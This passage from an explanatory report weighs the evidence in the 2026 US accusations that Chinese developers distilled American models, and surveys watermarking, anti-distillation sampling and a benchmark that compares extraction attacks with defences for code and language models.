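China's foreign ministry rejected the American advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered an earlier version of the accusation in June. The article quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a common industry technique and describes the claims as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list three months later.

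White House officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

The timing is a good argument against K3 being essentially a copy of Fable 5, since nobody trains a model of that kind from scratch in two weeks. Fable 5 could still have made a smaller contribution, because fine-tuning on collected answers comes late in training and takes much less time. The advisory claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data but doesn't state how much. The timing is also irrelevant to the accusation that Moonshot copied older Claude models.

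Several AI experts whom Shen quotes called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and argued that nobody had justified them. Some credited K3's performance to Moonshot's own technical innovations. Their objections show that the public evidence is thin, but don't include a rival estimate of how much distillation contributed. The evidence behind suspicions about other openly released models is similarly uncertain. In The Stack's *Stolen valor*, Joachim Schaeffer, who co-wrote a study of the question, cautions that "there's no proof".

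The accusers make stronger claims about the effect than their published evidence supports. In February, Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The advisory goes further and calls distillation the "critical core" of their development. It bases this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which reflect the companies' effort but don't measure how much they gained.

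The advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data taken from American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of those models includes Claude 3.7, which came out a month after R1, and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but the list is not evidence that those American models contributed to the original R1, released in January 2025.

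CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that the effect accumulates because Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of models they copy. It adds that this matters more as AI begins to speed up AI research, and notes MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. The argument is reasonable if copying contributed a lot to begin with, but that is disputed.

Published experiments are consistent with either a large or a small effect. SWE-agent-LM-32B gained 33 points from about 5,000 sessions, but its base model could hardly do the task. The larger model in the competitive programming study by Ficek and colleagues gained little, because it was already about as good as its teacher. The accused companies are closer to the second case in that they build strong models of their own. However, their alleged victims were often well ahead of them on agent tasks, which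 left them more to learn.

A direct measurement would require three versions of the same model:

- one trained with the sessions collected from Claude
- one trained on the same tasks, with sessions from the company's own model or an openly available one
- one trained without any of these sessions

The difference between the first two would show what Claude's answers in particular had added, and the third would show how much the tasks and extra training had contributed. The versions should be compared after any later reinforcement learning, which might let the weaker ones catch up. Only the accused companies could run this test on the real data.

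Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no scores. If it named the starting model and published the number of exchanges and the results before and after training, others could judge how far the finding applies to a company like Alibaba or Moonshot.

Neither of Anthropic's two reports gives a fidelity figure for any of the accused companies' models. Outsiders could produce one without the training data by running Claude, the suspected copy and several unrelated models on the same problems in the same agent program. A low divergence between Claude and the suspected copy would suggest that one had learned from the other, but it wouldn't show how much of the copy's coding ability came from the other model. Two of Oderinwale's ten agents run on DeepSeek models, but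 these didn't use the Claude models' usual agent program. Changing the program alone moved one model by 0.533, so the data can't show whether DeepSeek's models work like Claude.

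## Tracing and hindering copies of code models

Two models can resemble each other without either having learned from the other, so similarity alone is weak evidence of copying. A provider can get better evidence by putting a hidden statistical mark, or watermark, in its answers and looking for it in a suspected clone.

Proving that someone copied a model is only one of three aims a defence can have.

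| Aim | What the provider does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Spot extraction | Examines incoming queries | Flags copiers but not ordinary customers |
| Hinder training | Changes its answers | The clone learns less |
| Prove copying | Marks its answers, or tests the suspected clone | The test separates clones from unrelated models |

A defence can achieve one aim and fail at the others. A watermark, for example, may give the provider evidence for a legal claim without making the clone any less capable.

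### How a clone inherits a watermark

Much code has an exact equivalent. In Python, `[]` and `list()` both create an empty list, and `range(n)` does the same as `range(0, n)`. A watermark can use such pairs as follows:

1. The provider secretly picks several pairs and a preferred form for each.
2. Its API returns the preferred forms more often than usual, and the code works as before.
3. A copier trains a clone on the answers. Training raises the probability of whatever the victim wrote, so the clone also comes to favour those forms.
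4. The provider sends prompts to the suspected clone and counts how often each form appears.
5. A statistical test compares the counts with those expected from a model that never saw the marked answers.

Suppose unmarked models write `list()` 15% of the time, and the suspected clone writes it in 40 cases out of 100. The z-score gives the distance between the observed and expected counts in standard deviations:

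z = (40 − 15) / √(100 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 7.0

A count this high would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. However, the conclusion depends on the 15% baseline. A model trained on code by programmers who prefer `list()` would be flagged by the same test even if it were not a copy, so it is better to use several pairs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Large Language Model-Based Code Generation APIs via Watermarks*, proposed the first watermark for code generation APIs. They designed six schemes for replacing tokens with "synonyms" and derived more than 30 specific replacements from them. Their test for the watermark needs only the suspected model's output. They report that even attackers who know all the schemes can hardly remove the watermark without badly damaging the clone's accuracy.

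In *CodeGenGuard*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) later tested this watermark, which they call ToSyn, on two small code models. The clones inherited all four replacements tested. Even the weakest result had a p-value of about 10⁻¹², the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no watermark. ToSyn also lowered the larger model's HumanEval score only slightly, from 45.9% to 45.3%. But the watermark soon faded when the clones were trained further on ordinary code, which casts doubt on the claim that it is hard to remove. The clones also learned from the victim model's probabilities, which an API customer usually can't see.

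### Why code leaves less room than prose

General-purpose watermarks don't need a list of equivalents. In the best-known method, a secret rule randomly divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens before each word. The model adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token, which multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ. Someone who knows the rule can then count the green tokens in a text. If green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary and N_G of the text's N tokens are green, the score is:

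z = (N_G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

This rule works well for prose, where several words often fit. In code, syntax and earlier choices often leave only one sensible next token. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, give an example where the model was about to write `sum` after `return`. The rule had put `sum` on the red list and `mean` on the green list, so the model wrote `mean` and the program failed.

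With δ = 3, the odds of a green token rise about twentyfold. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the probability of the green one rises from 50% to 95%, which leaves clear evidence of the watermark. If the correct token is red and has a probability of 99.9%, and the only alternative is wrong but green, the wrong token's probability rises from 0.1% to 2%. The model still writes the red token 98% of the time, so the watermark leaves almost no evidence, but a program with 30 such tokens would contain at least one error about 45% of the time.

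SWEET, a method by Lee and colleagues, avoids most of this damage by watermarking only tokens for which the entropy of the model's choice is above a threshold. The detector ignores the other, more predictable tokens.

Ignoring predictable tokens also makes the test more sensitive. The human-written solutions in the three benchmarks that Lee and colleagues used average 57 tokens. In a hypothetical program of that length, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, 37 tokens might be predictable and 9 of them happen to be green, while the watermark makes 14 of the other 20 green. Counting every token gives a z-score of 2.7, but counting only the 20 unpredictable ones gives 4.6.

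The table shows results for StarCoder, an open code model. For each method, Lee and colleagues chose the settings that detected the most while lowering the pass@1 score by about a tenth. The detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of human-written programs. MBPP contains short Python tasks, and DS-1000 contains data science problems.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, no watermark | Pass@1, standard method | Pass@1, SWEET | Detected, standard method | Detected, SWEET |
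|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 32.6% | 40.2% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 33.8% | 17.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 23.7% | 15.2% | 38.4% |

SWEET more than doubled the detection rate on all three benchmarks, but it still missed most of the DS-1000 programs. On Java problems, it detected fewer programs than the standard method (45.7% compared with 51.8%), although SWEET's programs passed their tests slightly more often.

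The detector needs the original model, or a smaller relative, to estimate entropy, and it works best with the original prompt. Lee and colleagues trained no clones; they tested whether they could recognise a single program written by the marked model. The signal in a clone would probably be fainter, but the provider could collect thousands of the clone's outputs and test them together. These detection rates therefore don't show how well SWEET would identify a copied model.

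Other methods use the structure of code to decide where to put the mark. *Marking Code Without Breaking It* (2025) leaves syntax tokens unmarked, because changing one can stop a program from compiling. *Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models* uses the program's syntax tree to find parts the model can safely replace.

### A secret prompt for models with public weights

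CodeGenGuard uses a watermark to protect a developer who has published a model's weights. Anyone can download such a model, modify or distil it, and present the result as their own. The developer no longer controls the output, so the watermark has to be part of the model itself.

Yang and colleagues train the model to use a rare but harmless form, such as `print(x, flush=False)`, when the prompt begins with a secret string. To test a suspected copy, the developer gives it the same prompts with and without that string. With DeepSeek-Coder-1B, the rare form appeared in 69% of cases with the string and 1% without it. The test succeeded for all four replacements on both models, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. DeepSeek-Coder-1B's pass@1 score fell from 45.9% to 42.6% on HumanEval and hardly changed on MBPP.

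The test still detected the watermark after distillation, when student models were trained on the marked models' probabilities. It succeeded in all eight cases, with p-values of 0.00005 or lower. CodeMark, an earlier watermark designed to protect code datasets, failed in all eight.

That result doesn't apply when someone copies the model from its text output alone, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CodeGenGuard is weaker in that case. This is probably because ordinary queries don't contain the secret string, so the answers contain almost no trace of the marked behaviour, while the full probabilities may still contain some. A mark like ToSyn's, which appears in ordinary answers, suits an API better.

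### Room for a mark in each task

A watermark that works on one coding task may fail on another. According to *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025), CodeMark's verification rate drops to 50% on summarisation. ModMark, which hides its triggers in the model's token dictionary, works well on summarisation but not on code generation, where it can't consistently find places for the mark.

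Neither finding covers translation, so a comparison of all three tasks has to be inferred from how much the output can vary for a given input. Summaries should allow the most variation per word, because "returns", "gets" and "fetches" can often replace one another. But a summary has only about 8 to 18 words, so a tester would need many summaries. Synthesis should allow less variation per token, because syntax fixes much of a program.

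Translation should leave the least room for a watermark, since the input determines so much of the output, but some choices remain, such as `var total = 0;` or `int total = 0;` in C#. Having fewer choices makes detection slower, but it is still possible. If a watermark changes how often the clone uses each form by half as much, the provider needs roughly four times as many observations to reach the same z-score.

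A yes-or-no label has no equivalent form, so the provider could mark its output on clone detection or vulnerability detection only by giving some wrong answers.

### Do watermarks survive in reasoning traces?

Reasoning traces are long and mostly prose, so they should have more room for a watermark than the code that follows them. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student model inherits a watermark from its teacher's traces.

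TextSeal, developed at Meta, scores each possible next token instead of using green and red lists. A secret key and the three preceding tokens give each possible next token a number R between 0 and 1 that looks random. TextSeal picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Token | p | R | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
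| Open choice | `[]` | 60% | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| | `list()` | 40% | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Predictable choice | `[]` | 99% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| | `list()` | 1% | 0.8 | 0.0000000002 |

The secret number shifts the open choice to `list()`, but in the predictable one the model's most probable token is still chosen. Averaged over all possible keys, each token still appears with exactly its original probability. TextSeal alternates between two keys because a single key would always give the same answer to the same prompt. Its detector checks whether the chosen tokens have unusually high values of R, and gives more weight to those chosen when entropy was high.

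For the distillation test, a 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 5,000 mathematics problems. Sander and colleagues kept 2,352 of the traces marked with TextSeal and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on them. They fed the traces back to the student, recorded its most likely token at each position, and scored those predictions with the secret key. This detected the watermark with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰. The student also inherited two other watermarks, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini.

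This is strong evidence that a watermark can survive distillation. The watermark didn't make the traces less useful. Training on the marked traces raised the student's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 64.5% to 79.9%, while a student trained on unmarked traces reached 75.5%.

To run the test, the provider must have kept the traces it sent to the copier and must be able to get the clone's prediction at every position in a supplied text. These predictions are easy to get if the copier publishes the clone's weights, but a text-only API may not provide them. The experiment used mathematics rather than code, and leading commercial models don't normally return their full reasoning.

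The TextSeal watermark may slightly reduce performance on code. Sander and colleagues report a drop of 1 to 2 points on coding benchmarks and consider it within the normal variation between runs, but their table shows drops of 3.7 points on HumanEval, or about six problems, and roughly one point on MBPP. In the HumanEval programs that failed only with the watermark, the model had used a type such as `List[...]` without importing it, so a program could fail even if its algorithm was correct.

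### Making answers less useful for training

Changing a model's answers to hinder copying usually risks making them worse for honest customers too. Diao and colleagues designed Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS) to avoid this risk. It targets copiers who spread their queries over many accounts, as in the campaigns Anthropic reported.

A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens. LADS leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but controls those random numbers. It groups queries by meaning and counts how many queries in each group an account has sent. For example, two accounts that send their third query about leap years get the same random numbers, so they tend to get similar programs. Within each account, the answers are still independent and of normal quality.

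The copier's combined data is less varied than it looks. In the simplest version of the theory, K accounts send T queries each. With ordinary sampling, the bound on the gap between the clone's error on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). With LADS it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so adding accounts does not tighten the bound.

Diao and colleagues tested the LADS defence on code by training Qwen2.5-7B on answers from a much larger Qwen model. The smaller model solved 56.7% of HumanEval before training, 71.95% after training on ordinary answers and 65.2% after training on answers from LADS, so the defence removed a little under half of the gain.

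The experiment suited LADS, because each programming task appeared in ten wordings that the defence could group together. The researchers expect LADS to work less well when queries cover many different subjects. It could also inconvenience some honest users, such as researchers who send similar prompts from several accounts and want varied answers.

### Six attacks and ten defences under the same conditions

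The creators of most defences report favourable results, each using different models and data. The benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026 tests six extraction methods and ten defences under matched conditions. The copier sees only text and is normally limited to 1,000 queries. The researchers compared the extraction methods by copying Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the defences by copying Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct into Qwen2.5-7B.

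The benchmark doesn't test code models. Real users' chat prompts make up 80% of its query pool, and the rest comes from eleven datasets of mathematics, factual questions, science and common sense. Some of the chats may concern programming, but the pool has no dedicated code dataset, and none of the six accuracy tests involves writing code.

Accuracy in the next table is the average over those six tests. Fidelity is a BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the clone's answer with the victim's. It is rescaled so that unrelated texts score roughly zero. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones.

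| Attack | How the clone learns | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Imitates the victim's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Imitates only the answer text extracted from each response | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | Compares its own attempts with the victim's answers | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | Starts from the SeqKD clone and learns to prefer the victim's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
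| GAD | Learns to fool a discriminator | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | Imitates answers to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

QEDKS has the highest fidelity but ranks fourth in accuracy, while SODA has the highest accuracy. Both leads are very small, and Liu and colleagues give no margins of error. Model Leeching is more convincing evidence that accuracy and fidelity can diverge. Its accuracy is within 0.1 points of the best, but its fidelity is by far the lowest, because the clone learned the solutions but not the victim's way of presenting them.

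The clones' accuracy is weak evidence of how much they learned, because the benchmark doesn't report the starting model's score. Four of the attacks were also run with 100 queries, and their clones scored between 59.9% and 61.7%, about the same as with 1,000, so most of the accuracy probably came from the starting model. With 10,000 queries, SeqKD's accuracy was still 60.5%, but its fidelity fell to 0.139 and its repetition rose to 0.464. GAD may have done poorly partly because it was given few queries, since the original GAD experiment used 200,000 answers.

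**Query detection.** Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on batches of 50 queries. MMD and PRADA check for an unusual overall distribution of queries, and SEAT checks for unusual similarity among the queries.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Ordinary batches wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

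MMD and SEAT easily detected QEDKS because it had expanded three starting questions into almost a thousand related ones. SeqKD drew on the mixed pool, and its queries looked like ordinary traffic. The error rates for ordinary traffic are very rough because they are based on only four batches, so PRADA's 25% reflects a single misclassified batch.

Someone copying a single coding skill might send unusually uniform requests, such as thousands to translate Java into C#. But a company moving its own Java software to C# would send similar requests, so a detector that flagged this pattern might also flag honest customers.

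Three defences change the victim model's answers. ADS steers the victim towards tokens that should harm a clone's learning, DOGe retrains the victim's output layer for a similar purpose, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each answer before release. The table gives the clones' accuracy.

| Attack | Unchanged answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
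| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Only ADS against QEDKS lowered the clone's score by more than about one point, and in two cases the clone scored slightly higher with the defence than without it. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the changes would worsen the answers ordinary users get, so even the 3.5-point reduction may not be worthwhile.

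The benchmark tested three watermarks meant to survive training: ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity. Zhao, Wang and Li (2023) had reported in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking* that GINSEW beat earlier methods at identifying suspected copies by 19 to 29 points of mean average precision when attackers tried to remove the watermark. In the benchmark, however, GINSEW's signal was practically zero in every clone. ADFP's signal was absent from the SeqKD and SODA clones and very weak in the QEDKS clone.

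Radioactivity, which uses green and red lists, produced a more worrying result. Its p-value was 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for the QEDKS clone trained on watermarked answers and 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ for one trained on unmarked answers, so the watermark did not explain the low value. Without the second clone as a control, a provider could have presented the first p-value as strong evidence that the copier had used its watermarked answers.

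The contrast with TextSeal probably comes from differences in the amount of evidence and the test method. Sander and colleagues had more than 2,000 long traces and replayed those traces to the student, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 answers and tested the clones on new prompts. A watermark may be much easier to find when the provider knows which answers the copier used.

Rewriting the marked answers before training weakened some of the signals, but it cut the clones' fidelity by more than half and sometimes their accuracy as well.

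**Comparing multiple-choice answers.** DuFFin, the tenth defence, asks the victim and a suspected clone the same 508 multiple-choice questions and measures how often they agree. It leaves the victim's answers unchanged. The three clones agreed with the victim on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions, and four models that had not learned from its answers in the experiment agreed on between 28% and 71%. If we pair each clone with each of those models, the clone has the higher score in only 2 of the 12 pairs, while guessing would give about 6.

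The model with 71% agreement was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which comes from the same family as the victim. Its developer may have trained both models on similar data, which would make them agree without any extraction. A provider that relied on this test could accuse the wrong model and miss the actual clones.
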